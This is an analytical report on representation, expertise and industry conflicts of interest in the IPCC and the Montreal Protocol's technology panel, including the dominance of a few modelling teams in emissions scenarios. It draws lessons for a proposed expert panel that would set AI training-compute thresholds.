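The headline figure of 51% counts people by nationality or something close to it. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that half of the IPCC's authors are citizens of countries in the global South, but only 280, or 42% of all the authors, work at institutions there. At least fifty or so southern citizens must therefore work in the North.

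Tandon counts 90 countries by workplace, compared with the IPCC's 111. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 authors who are Indian citizens work outside India. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, one of them an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. The cities report, a separate volume in the same cycle, has 97 authors, of whom 51 are citizens of southern countries and 39 work in the South.

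The IPCC's regional figures and Tandon's count by workplace may differ most for Africa. The IPCC's 15.7% comes to about 104 people, while Tandon finds around 70, although the two may define the regions slightly differently.

Scientists told Carbon Brief that southern experts often find it easier to join the IPCC through a northern institution. So some of the gap comes from the nomination system and some from ordinary migration. Whether the gap matters depends on what the seats are for. A Kenyan climatologist in London may know Kenya's weather records as well as anyone in Nairobi, but the experience, contacts and prestige of authorship go to a British university, and the Kenyan government may not feel represented on the panel.

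The IPCC has not settled whether to measure geographic balance by citizenship or residence. At a meeting on diversity that it held in September 2025, the 114 participants' suggestions to the Bureau included evaluating which measure would serve its goals better and considering minimum numbers for under-represented subregions and groups, though participants did not always agree on these suggestions. In the 2026 review, IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz argued that if the IPCC's trust fund pays for citizens of poor countries who have long lived in rich ones, the support effectively returns to the donors.

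Developing countries also vary widely in income. In the sixth assessment, only 14% of authors came from countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, according to Standring, so much of the developing-country share must come from better-off countries such as China and Brazil.

### How American scientists still take part

In February 2025 President Donald Trump pulled the US out of the session in Hangzhou where governments agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment. He also ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the US Global Change Research Program to stop work on IPCC assessments, according to a news report that Tandon cites. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the government to withdraw from the IPCC altogether.

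Tandon counts 55 authors at American institutions in the seventh assessment, second to Britain's 59 and ahead of Australia's 34, Germany's 32 and China's 29. The American count is down from 74 in the sixth assessment, and its share of all authors has fallen from 10% to 8%. The heaviest loss was in government science. NOAA had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, whose entry gives a retirement date of 30 April 2025.

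The rules made this possible because governments are not the only bodies that can nominate authors. Americans could not be nominated through the federal government, so American universities with observer status gathered nominations through the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society. The selectors could also have picked Americans whose work they knew. In March 2026 the IPCC still listed an American, Kate Calvin, as co-chair of Working Group III.

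A compute panel would depend on such a route far more than the IPCC does. The IPCC could lose every American author and still have over 600 people. A compute panel that accepted only government nominees would lose most of the known experts if the US government nominated no one.

### What happens inside the chapter teams

Members of a chapter team do not always have a say in the chapter. The IPCC's own Task Group on Gender collected the largest body of evidence on this, through a questionnaire sent to 1,520 contributors, and reported the results in 2019. It received 533 replies, from 39% of the women and 28% of the men. At least three-quarters of respondents rated their experience of being respected and listened to as good or excellent, and 89% were positive about what they had learned.

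The gaps appeared when the questions turned to who had influence:

| Statement | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All points of view were represented in discussions | 64% | 78% |
| Saw a woman being ignored | 52% | 30% |
| Saw someone else take credit for a woman's idea | 38% | 24% |
| Lack of confidence to challenge others limited own contribution | 40% | 26% |
| Childcare limited own contribution | 44% | 24% |

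About a third of the women said that someone had implied at least once that they were there only because of their gender. This is a drawback of balance rules that the selection statistics don't measure. The results are uncertain because the response rate was low and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But that would not easily explain why the men and women who answered reported seeing such different things, unless the men had noticed less.

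More than a hundred women authors answered an earlier survey, published in 2018. Many of them reported being treated well and being able to influence the text, while others thought that some women were poorly represented and heard. Race, nationality, command of English and discipline all affected their experiences.

Connors and colleagues surveyed Working Group I's authors and Review Editors in early 2022, and 152 of 234 replied, a strong response rate of 65%. But their report comes from the office that ran the process, and the people with the most to say may not have replied. African scientists held 9% of the seats but sent 3% of the replies, or about five. Some authors had stopped contributing midway and probably did not answer the survey.

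Even so, the survey found that 89% of authors from developed countries saw some benefit in working online, which the pandemic forced on everyone from 2020, compared with 66% of those from developing countries. These figures count only authors who answered yes or no. Developing-country authors also preferred to hold activities across working groups in person. A compute panel that met by video to revise its threshold every few months would save time and money but might lose some of its members' contributions.

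The open answers contained sharper complaints. One Lead Author from the South-West Pacific wrote that western European voices had dominated the drafting of the summary for policymakers, the short version that governments approve line by line. Yamina Saheb, who began working with the IPCC in 2019, told The Intercept (2022) that the treatment of researchers from the global South had stunned her. *Adverse Climate* collects sixth-assessment authors' narratives about the barriers that southern authors and people of colour faced. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) draw on their own time in that assessment to argue the claim in their title, *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they establish that the problem exists, but the surveys are a better guide to how common it is.

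*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, a 2021 article by Standring and Lidskog, reports that the author teams as a whole had become more diverse, but that this was only partly true of the senior authors. Diversity also still differed between working groups.

The plainest measure of who does the work may be the Contributing Authors, whom no balance rule covers. In Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment:

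| Region | Selected authors and editors | Contributing Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9% | 2% |
| Asia | 21% | 12% |
| Europe | 39% | 53% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 15% | 21% |

The US supplied 105 Contributing Authors, Britain 79 and Germany 62. China, with 26, was the only developing country in the top ten. Lead Authors who needed help seem to have turned to people they knew, and some relied on them heavily. One Coordinating Lead Author said outside contributors had been essential for developing the figures. Connors and colleagues asked whether Contributing Authors who go far beyond their role should become Lead Authors, which would recognise their work but make the teams less balanced.

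The people who sign an IPCC chapter are a balanced group, but those who supply material for it are much less balanced. Some chapters also rely on emissions scenarios from a small number of modelling teams. A compute panel with a balanced membership would have the same division if it relied on a few American offices for its estimates.

Governments make the final decisions on the summary, and their influence is uneven too. In 2026, Bureau members from developing countries asked for support for an additional delegate and extra days, because approval sessions overrun and split into parallel groups that a small delegation cannot cover. Nory pointed out that the rules set no minimum attendance for approving a report, so a few governments, mostly from developed countries, could approve key passages while others were absent. She wants the rules to require at least half the members to be present.

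### Does balance dilute expertise?

One objection to balancing author teams is that selectors may pass over a stronger candidate, which gives the chapter a weaker author. Some people inside the IPCC accept part of this. Cromwell Lukorito, a Bureau member, spoke in the 2026 review of a "tension between regional representation and expertise", which he thought more detailed criteria could ease. A member of the panel's leadership or support staff told Standring and Lidskog that it may help to bring in people who don't start with the best qualifications or publication record, because they develop by taking part. That person was defending balance as training, while conceding that some seats go to people who are not yet the strongest available.

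Uneven workloads are another concern, because if some authors contribute little, the rest have more work. Between the fourth and sixth assessments, the volume of climate literature grew by more than 500% and review comments by more than 260%, while chapter teams grew much less. But Connors and colleagues do not link drop-out to region or weaker credentials. They could only guess at the reasons, which may include illness, other commitments, or an author's feeling that nobody wanted their contribution. When an author leaves, the IPCC usually looks for a replacement with similar expertise from the same region, so in practice it treats expertise and regional balance as compatible.

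Defenders of balance make two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that a wider team notices things a narrow one misses. This is plausible for climate, where impacts vary from place to place and some of the evidence is local. Regional-chapter authors were significantly more likely than others to review literature in languages other than English, and respondents suggested more diverse teams as a way to widen the sources further. But this finding compares types of chapter, not balanced and unbalanced teams. None of these studies compares the quality of chapters by the make-up of their teams, so neither this claim nor the dilution argument has been tested directly.

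The other claim is that balance makes reports more widely accepted. One IPCC contributor told Standring and Lidskog that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative. This is an insider's opinion, but it fits the IPCC's purpose, since governments have to accept its reports before they can use them in negotiations.

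Standring warns that if acceptance is the only motive, selection turns into box-ticking. Selectors focus on gender, region and previous experience because these are easy to count, and give less attention to differences of discipline or viewpoint. He cites research on Working Group III which found that authors nominally from the South had often built their careers through northern universities and networks, so a team may satisfy the rule and still think alike.

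The dilution argument is stronger for a compute panel than for the IPCC, mainly because the panel is smaller. A chapter team of fourteen to eighteen can include one or two authors who are still learning, but a panel of ten that has to rerun and defend an efficiency estimate would be noticeably weaker without one strong member. The blind-spot argument also holds, but it supports choosing members who have particular knowledge (of Chinese sources, for instance) and are independent of the main estimators. A rule that counts only nationality and gender would select such members by chance.

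## IPCC emissions scenarios: balanced authors, few modelling teams

The best-known number in the IPCC's sixth assessment, a 43% cut in greenhouse gases by 2030, came from computer models built and run mostly in Europe. Balanced chapter teams then assessed the results. That makes emissions scenarios the closest climate parallel to compute forecasting. Developing and transition countries supplied 44% of the assessment's authors but very little of this modelling evidence. Of the 1,202 scenarios at the centre of the mitigation report, 65 came from a model built in a developing country, all of them from Brazil's COFFEE model.

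### What the models do

An integrated assessment model joins simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate in one calculation, as Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Annex III*, the mitigation report's guide to its methods. The modeller supplies assumptions about population, growth and the cost of technologies, and often a carbon budget, the total CO2 the world may still emit. Many models then look for the cheapest way to stay within the budget. In simplified form, they

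minimise Σ c(r, t) / (1 + ρ)^t, subject to Σ e(r, t) ≤ B

where c is the cost and e the emissions in region r and year t, ρ is the discount rate (how much less a future cost counts than a present one), and B is the budget. The result is a scenario, a set of figures for each region's energy use, land use, income and emissions over the decades.

B covers the whole world, so the calculation puts each cut wherever it costs least. If avoiding the next tonne would cost $100 in Canada and $40 in Kenya, the scenario puts the cut in Kenya. The equation has no term for who should pay for it.

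Some models simulate the effects of a policy without looking for the cheapest path. According to the IPCC's summary, around half of its global scenarios use least-cost approaches.

### From 2,425 scenarios to one percentage

Modelling teams, not the IPCC, run these models. For the sixth assessment, the teams sent their scenarios to a database hosted by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. According to IIASA, a scenario qualified if a journal had accepted it by 11 October 2021 or if it appeared in a report that the IPCC judged eligible.

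Teams submitted 2,425 global scenarios. The authors could estimate the warming for 1,594 of them, and 1,202 of those also passed the quality checks, according to the IPCC's draft of the annex. To get a warming estimate, a scenario had to run to 2100 and report the main greenhouse gases, so the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* did not get one. No scenario from C3IAM, a Chinese model, got one either. Five of its 14 scenarios passed the quality checks but apparently did not report enough gases.

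Four model families produced 68% of the remaining scenarios. The countries in the table come from Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*.

| Model family | Country | Scenarios kept | Share of 1,202 | Share of the 97 strictest 1.5°C scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMIND | Germany | 297 | 25% | 42% |
| MESSAGE-GLOBIOM | Austria | 266 | 22% | 21% |
| IMAGE | Netherlands | 142 | 12% | 7% |
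| POLES | Belgium | 114 | 9% | 4% |
| All others | | 383 | 32% | 26% |

A single comparison project, ENGAGE, accounts for 591 of the 1,202.

The 43% figure is the median of the 97 scenarios in the last column, which keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The middle 90% run from 34% to 60%. The annex warns that the collection "is not a statistical sample", since it depends on who submitted what, but the summary for policymakers still gave medians. Negotiators then cited 43% in the decision of the 2022 UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh.

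Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, tested how much this matters by removing one model at a time and recalculating. CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* summarises the results. Without REMIND, the 43% emissions cut becomes 50%, because near-term emissions fall more slowly in REMIND than in other models. The median reduction in gas use by 2050 shrinks from 43% to 29%. Removing the model with the second most scenarios moves the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gases from 2098 to 2086.

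So a widely quoted target would have been seven points higher if one group had submitted nothing. The shift is well inside the 34–60% range, but negotiators quoted only the median. Giving each model equal weight does not straightforwardly solve the problem. *AR6 scenarios database* (2023), from CICERO and Imperial College London, also concludes that the way the database is currently curated favours particular models.

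### The equity critique

Researchers in India challenged the scenarios in *Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023), which analysed 556 scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C or 2°C and divide the world into ten regions. The peer-reviewed version has the same title (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024). Two models, REMIND and MESSAGE-GLOBIOM, produced 49% of the 556 scenarios. European models produced about 82%, American ones 7%, Brazil's 6% and Japan's 4%.

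The team did not rerun any models. They read off what the scenarios give each region in 2050:

- **Income.** In the 1.5°C scenarios, income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa rises from about $3,000 in 2020 to $9,000 in 2050. In North America it rises from $55,000 to $72,000.
- **Energy.** A North American uses six to eight times as much energy as a person in Sub-Saharan Africa, counting all sources and not only fossil fuels.
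- **Carbon removal.** Developing countries do 65–85% of the CO2 removal that takes place before the world reaches net zero, through forests and carbon capture.
- **Near-term cuts.** In the 1.5°C scenarios, emissions fall faster between 2020 and 2030 in China and Sub-Saharan Africa than in developed countries.

They conclude that the scenarios meet the temperature goals by holding down growth and energy use in poor countries, and give developed countries a disproportionate share of the remaining carbon budget. They argue that the averages should not be used in UN climate decisions, because the climate convention requires equity as well as good science.

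The income figures partly support the claim that the scenarios "perpetuate" inequality. The income gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa widens from $52,000 to $63,000 per person, but the ratio falls from about 18 to 8, so the answer depends on which measure matters more. The energy and carbon removal figures are harder to dismiss, since the scenarios give the poorest regions much less energy and much of the land-based carbon removal.

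Kanitkar and Jayaraman trace the pattern to the method as well as the assumptions. Least-cost calculation shifts cuts towards poorer regions, and most of the models also use a weighting that preserves present income differences. They then built their own 1.5°C scenarios in which developed countries cut faster. Cumulative emissions between 2020 and 2050 came to 487 and 488 billion tonnes, against 486 billion in the IPCC's median scenario. This is good evidence that the carbon budget does not determine the split between regions. It does not show that the alternative is politically feasible, and the new scenarios include the critics' own value judgements, such as every country converging on the same energy use per person.

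### The modellers' reply

Modellers have conceded much of this. In *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) accept that modelling groups are mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that this limits which perspectives are included. Of the 23 researchers who wrote the review, 14 are affiliated with IIASA. The review responds to equity critiques in general and does not examine the Indian team's figures.

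In defence of the models, they write that a single worldwide carbon price is often a diagnostic device that readers sometimes mistake for a policy recommendation. Where cuts happen is also separate from who pays, so rich countries could finance cuts elsewhere, although the transfers would be contentious and run from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions. The models can include fairness if the scenario's design calls for it, but otherwise they tend to default to the cheapest path. Pachauri and colleagues also point out that in the most widely used storyline about future growth, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has recently.

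This answers the criticism that the models cannot represent a fair outcome, but it is less help to a government that has to negotiate over a median of scenarios that mostly left fairness out. The summary for policymakers states that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, but people who cite the median rarely mention this.

Some changes are under way for the seventh assessment. One goal of a 2023 workshop on scenarios was to make the people who build them more diverse, according to slides from the IPCC (2023). Pachauri and colleagues want modellers to give regions different carbon budgets from the start and to track the finance that would go with them. They also want sustained funding for researchers from under-represented regions, and they warn against consulting them only to legitimise decisions already made.

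The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* reports that seventh-assessment authors have also published open letters inviting submissions to a new open database. The IAMC is the modellers' own association, and the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* describes the call as a community effort that the IPCC did not issue. An open call may bring in more teams, but it relies on volunteers, and a team that can produce a hundred scenarios will still supply more of the database than one that can produce five.

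### The network inside the author teams

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, give reasons to doubt that balanced chapter teams could have corrected for this by treating the dominant models sceptically. They studied the 279 people who worked on the fifth assessment's mitigation report, published in 2014. They used CVs and the report's bibliography to map who had written papers together and whose work the report cited. They also surveyed 275 authors and co-chairs, of whom only 62 replied.

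They identified a dominant group of 44 authors, made up of the 20 who linked the most others in the co-authorship network and everyone with more than 15 papers cited in the report. Of these, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Newcomers made up 73% of the fifth assessment's authors but only 32% of the dominant group.

| | Northern authors | Southern authors |
|---|---|---|
| In the writing team | 178 | 101 |
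| With no work cited in the report | 22 (12%) | 49 (49%) |

The 38 most-cited authors accounted for 53% of the citations to the team's own work. Two of the 38 worked in large emerging economies, Brazil and South Africa, and the rest worked in the EU or the United States. Three of the 35 Coordinating Lead Authors had no work cited, and all three were from the South.

IIASA was at the centre of a network of authors. Nineteen of the authors had worked there, and 99 had either worked there or written with someone who had. These 99 included 34 of the 44, and 53% of the authors of the summary for policymakers. A survey respondent from the South said that the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves".

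A few modelling teams dominated partly because researchers published papers to fill gaps identified in an assessment. The report's managers encouraged this, and 67% of respondents from the dominant group said they had done so, compared with 46% of other respondents. One author, Detlef van Vuuren, had 73 publications cited. The practice lets the same researchers produce evidence, assess it and then plan the next round, which newcomers cannot easily do. It is also a sensible way to fill gaps quickly, and a report on modelling could hardly ignore the leading modellers.

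The survey is thin, and Hughes and Paterson acknowledge that their cut-offs for the group of 44 are somewhat arbitrary. Citation counts may also understate Southern work published in languages other than English. Hughes and Paterson did not test whether a different team would have reached different conclusions. Esteve Corbera, who worked with them on an earlier study of the same network, wrote that it did not aim to challenge the validity of the report's messages.

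This narrowness extends beyond one report. Gusheva and colleagues (2024), in *Changing role of integrated assessment modeling*, found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the US dominate the field, though the field's influence on the IPCC fell in the sixth assessment.

Hughes and Paterson recommend letting Southern authors serve in several assessments to gain the experience and contacts that the dominant group already has. This is in tension with the IPCC's aim of including newcomers. A compute panel that replaced its members every year or two to improve balance would also give new members little time to build experience and contacts.

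### What carries over to a compute panel

Balanced authorship neither diversified the evidence nor prevented a dispute over it. Developing countries had helped to choose the IPCC's authors and had approved its outline, but their governments still pressed for more detail on the regional split during approval of the mitigation summary. Kanitkar and Jayaraman say the final text offered only sketchy information. The governments approved it anyway. The critics then took the dispute to the UN climate talks, where Jayaraman and Kanitkar, in *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, questioned whether the scenarios were relevant to the Global Stocktake, the periodic review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

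The UN decisions still included the 43% figure, so the dispute has had only a modest practical effect so far. The critics accept the case for more Southern authors, but they write that the seventh assessment must go "beyond the adequate representation of Third World scholars".

More than 50 models sent scenarios to the IPCC's database, whereas compute forecasting depends on a handful of groups. The test that Sognnæs and Peters ran is easy to copy. Take the five yearly rates of efficiency improvement set out earlier (2.1x, 2.8x, 6x, 16x and 60x) and use the median to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after one year:

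| Estimates used | Median rate | Threshold after one year |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Without MIRI's two | 2.83x | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Without the two led from Epoch AI | 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The threshold varies more than fivefold depending on which organisation is left out. The exercise is crude because a panel would weigh the methods and not just take a median, and because MIRI's two figures summarise a single analysis. Still, a panel could publish such a table with every revision to show governments how much the number depends on one organisation.

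The parallel does not extend to fairness. An emissions scenario assigns incomes, energy and emissions cuts to regions, so people who dispute its fairness are disputing its contents. A measured trend in efficiency is not divided by region. If developers need a third as much compute as they did a year ago, that is true in both Lagos and San Francisco, provided developers in both cities know the methods. An Indian or Brazilian team that reran the calculation might correct an error, but it would have no regional shares to reallocate.

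Fairness would become an issue again when the panel turned the trend into a threshold. Kanitkar and Jayaraman complain that scenarios start from current emissions and so reward countries that have already polluted. A government without a frontier developer could object similarly to a falling cap, which would stop its companies from training models as large as those that American and Chinese companies had already built. Better measurement would not settle that objection, which concerns the treaty's terms.

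Efficiency estimates are also easier to check than emissions scenarios. A panel that predicted a threefold improvement could compare its prediction with the models released over the following year, especially if a treaty gave it access to training records, whereas nobody can test a scenario for 2050 today. Producing a rival estimate also takes less work. Small groups working largely from public data produced most of the efficiency figures, while Pachauri and colleagues expect the deeper reforms of their models to need larger teams and several years of development. A compute panel could therefore commission a second or third independent estimate before its first revision. The IPCC is not set up to do this because it assesses published work.

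## The Montreal Protocol's technical panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for a limit that governments tighten on expert advice. Its technical experts assess published work, as IPCC authors do, but they also estimate how much of a chemical the world still needs, what could replace it and what that would cost. Governments use these estimates to decide how much factories may make. The controls are driving the ozone layer's gradual recovery, according to an American government report that Axios (2025) covered in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*.

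### How the limits tighten

Most controlled chemicals have a schedule that cuts production and consumption in steps. Governments, which the treaty calls parties, can speed up a schedule by agreeing an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically. Adding a chemical requires an "amendment", which countries have to ratify. The parties tightened schedules in 1990, 1992 and 1997, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, cuts hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it. A compute treaty could likewise let parties lower the threshold by adjustment but require an amendment for a new kind of limit, such as one on the compute a model uses to answer questions.

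The parties must review the controls at least every four years, using evidence from expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes, costs and remaining needs. Five committees do most of its detailed work, on foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. The *TEAP Primer*, written for new delegates by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat at the UN Environment Programme, explains that TEAP reports every year, reviews requests for exemptions and answers specific questions from the parties, but does not recommend policy.

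### The membership rules

The parties adopted TEAP's current terms of reference in 2012, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. The panel should have about 18 to 22 members, including two or three panel co-chairs, the co-chairs of each committee (normally two), and two to four senior experts with skills that the co-chairs lack. Each committee should have about 20 members.

The "overall goal" is for about half the members of the panel and its committees to come from Article 5 parties, which are developing countries, including China, that get extra time to comply with the treaty. The panel should take gender and geographical balance into account, and the choice of committee co-chairs must promote a balance of geography, gender and expertise. The rules set no minimum share for women and no limit on members of any one nationality.

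Temporary task forces normally last no more than a year. They need only a balance of expertise, but their reports must explain how the panel chose the members. A compute panel could use the same arrangement for narrow jobs, such as rerunning an efficiency estimate.

Only governments can nominate panel members. The parties appoint them at their annual meeting for up to four years, and can reappoint them. Committee co-chairs appoint the committees' other members in consultation with governments. A government that nominated nobody to TEAP would leave its experts off the panel, whereas the IPCC's selectors could still reach American scientists through universities after the United States withdrew.

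### The list of missing skills

At least once a year, TEAP must publish a matrix of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs, including its geographical needs. The nomination form asks governments whether they have consulted it. These are some of the entries for May 2026 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026):

| Committee | Missing skill | Where from |
|---|---|---|
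| Fire suppression | Halons in merchant shipping, and their recovery from scrapped ships | Pakistan |
| Fire suppression | HFCs and alternatives | Central or South America, Middle East, southern Africa |
| Foams | Extruded polystyrene production | India and China |
| Medical and chemicals | Electronics manufacturing | East Asia, developed countries |
| Refrigeration | None | |

In several entries on the published list of gaps, the place seems to follow from the skill, since someone who knows how Pakistani shipbreakers recover halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers, will probably be in Pakistan. This combines geography and expertise better than a bare quota, which a government can satisfy with anyone who has the right passport. A compute panel's list might ask for someone who can check Chinese training data against the original documents, or for an auditor from a country with no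 large developer. Governments still have to find and nominate people to fill the published gaps.

### Who sits on the panel in 2026

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has 21 members, of whom ten (48%) come from developing countries and six (29%) are women (TEAP 2026). It almost meets its goal for members from developing countries, and its share of women is about the same as in American AI research. Based on the countries listed in *2026 Progress Report*, the co-chairs' slides (Maranion, Pizano and Woodcock 2026), Asia and Latin America have five members each, Europe and the US four each, Australia two and Africa one (from Egypt).

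Senior experts account for much of the panel's geographic balance. Five of the six come from developing countries, compared with five of the panel's other 15 members, who all chair the panel or a committee. The panel is over its limit of four senior experts, and removing two of the five from developing countries would lower the developing-country share to 42%. When the parties appointed members in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/16*, they pointed out that the rules provide for only "a limited number" of senior experts.

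The committees come fairly close to half as well. This table counts the country listed beside each name and leaves out consulting experts:

| Body | Members | From developing countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Methyl bromide committee | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Fire suppression committee | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Refrigeration committee | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| Foams committee | 19 | 8 | 42% |
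| Medical and chemicals committee | 39 | 16 | 41% |

As at the IPCC, a member's listed country can differ from the country where they work. At least four of the 18 on the refrigeration committee work in rich countries: at IIASA in Austria, the University of Birmingham, a firm in Bologna and an American national laboratory.

Two committees have about twice the recommended number of members. The medical and chemicals committee added three people in 2026 to strengthen its global balance and expertise. Adding members lets a committee improve its balance without losing a specialist, but a compute panel drawing on a few dozen candidates would soon run out of people to add.

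### Experts from the regulated companies

TEAP relies heavily on people who work for the industries it advises on. About three-quarters of the foams committee work for companies, including Dow, DuPont and China's Wanhua Chemical. Some of this knowledge is concentrated in a few companies or regions. One company makes almost all the pharmaceutical-grade HFCs used as propellants in asthma inhalers, and Europe makes about half of the world's propellant inhalers. The committee that covers inhalers has members from AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, but also from Cipla in India and Beximco in Bangladesh.

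The main safeguard is disclosure. Every year, members declare their interests and the source of any funding for their participation, and they report changes within 30 days. The secretariat publishes the declarations. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*, Takeshi Eriguchi, co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee, declares a senior management job at AGC, which makes HFCs and other controlled chemicals. In the secretariat's *TEAP members*, Marta Pizano of Colombia, who co-chairs the panel and the methyl bromide committee, declares consulting work for the agencies that implement the treaty's projects.

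Having such a job does not disqualify anyone. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts. If discussion fails to resolve a conflict, three-quarters of the panel can bar the member from a defined area of work. The member may still be allowed to join the discussion but not the decision, and even a fully excluded member can answer questions if the panel asks.

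TEAP and its committees still have more than 150 volunteers under these rules, which partly answers Saudi Arabia's worry at the IPCC that disclosure forms would put experts off. On a compute panel, though, one clause could exclude laboratory staff from discussing what they know best. Members may refuse to disclose an interest to protect commercial secrets or national security, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. Letting laboratory staff answer questions without taking part in decisions would suit them better.

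The goal of filling half the seats from developing countries also does not protect against one company's influence. Kingspan and Huntsman each have two people on the foams committee, one counted towards the developed countries and the other, listed under Turkey or Singapore, towards the developing ones. Under the guidelines, members' affiliations should be balanced "so far as possible", but there is no maximum per employer. A compute panel would have the same problem if it let a laboratory's London and Bangalore offices each supply a member.

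### How the parties ended halon production

The halon phase-out shows how a technical finding can keep a limit in force. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties tightened the treaty's schedules and adopted a test for exemptions that the halons committee (now the fire suppression committee) had helped write. A use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and no acceptable alternative was available. A country seeking an exemption also had to show that banked or recycled halon could not meet the need.

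Governments then asked for exemptions. The committee reviewed the requests in 1993 and 1994 and found that alternatives existed for almost all the requested uses, particularly in new installations. No request met the condition on existing stocks. The parties refused the exemptions on the committee's advice. Halon production for fire protection ended in developed countries in 1994 and in developing countries in 2010, and no government has asked for an exemption since.

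The parties decided this by consensus, as they always have, and in July 2026 the treaty's executive secretary still hoped to avoid a first vote. Agreeing on the test beforehand probably made consensus easier, because the committee only had to say whether each request met it. A compute treaty could likewise settle its reference model and formula first and leave the panel to supply the numbers.

It is hard to establish what developing-country experts contributed to the halon decision. The committees write their reports by consensus, admit no observers and share drafts only with members, so the published findings are attributed to the whole group. Reports must include minority views, but they do not identify individual contributions.

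Their part is easier to see with methyl bromide. Pizano co-chairs the committee that reviewed countries' requests to keep using it on crops after the phase-out. Each request took most of a year. Governments applied by 24 January, the committee published its first recommendations in May, delegates discussed them in the summer, and the parties decided at the end of the year. A compute panel would need a faster timetable. The last request came in 2025, and the phase-out has eliminated about 62,000 tonnes of use over 30 years. Chinese research has also pointed to unexplained emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, and TEAP reported this to the parties, which suggests that the panel does not ignore awkward findings.

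The parties do not always act on the advice. In 1992 they exempted methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping, because they believed nothing else worked as well. The committee has since found feasible alternatives for about 35% of this use, but the exemption remains. It covered about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, and atmospheric concentrations of the gas have stopped falling.

Scientists can check TEAP's estimates against atmospheric measurements, but a compute panel could not check estimates of training compute this way. The fire suppression committee estimates that the remaining stock of halon 1301, which aircraft still need, will run out in 2035, give or take four years. It used two methods, one giving 2031–2039 and the other 2033–2037. Its emissions model agrees well with atmospheric measurements up to 2024, assuming that about 26% of the halon made as a raw material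 for other chemicals escapes.

### Disputes over seats and numbers

In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on how to organise TEAP, and argued about it again in Bangkok in July 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the UK and the EU wanted to split the medical and chemicals committee in two. TEAP preferred one committee with two formal subcommittees and a fourth co-chair. The US questioned how far TEAP could rely on committees' own views of whether they needed restructuring, and TEAP conceded that asking them might have introduced bias.

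Australia said that senior experts should not sit on the panel and a committee at the same time. Three of the six senior experts do, and two of those three are from developing countries. If Australia's proposal were adopted and they kept their panel seats, the refrigeration committee would have fewer members from developing countries.

Saudi Arabia insisted that any change in membership preserve both technical expertise and the representation of developing countries, including very hot ones. This was partly a technical point, because equipment may perform differently in extreme heat. When Bahrain asked how one type of air-conditioning system performs in such climates, the refrigeration committee replied that it had no evidence. The panel's only African member is from Egypt, and Senegal asked for more African participation, mentoring and regular renewal of the membership.

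TEAP replied that it needed governments' help to improve its gender, geographical and age balance. This is fair, since governments control the nominations, though committee co-chairs can also suggest names. The panel gives priority to expertise and says it also makes every effort to achieve balance. The parties left the questions of organisation and membership for their November meeting in Kigali.

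Vacancies may be a bigger problem than the panel's structure. Members are unpaid and can spend up to half their working time on the panel. Retirements have left the foams committee short of people who know how companies make the gases that expand foam. The fire suppression committee has co-chairs from the UK and the US and is looking for one from a developing country, but says that person would need support for their time and travel. The terms of all six senior experts end in 2026, as do those of all 38 ordinary members of the refrigeration committee. The parties can reappoint the senior experts, but the places of half the panel's developing-country members depend on that round of appointments.

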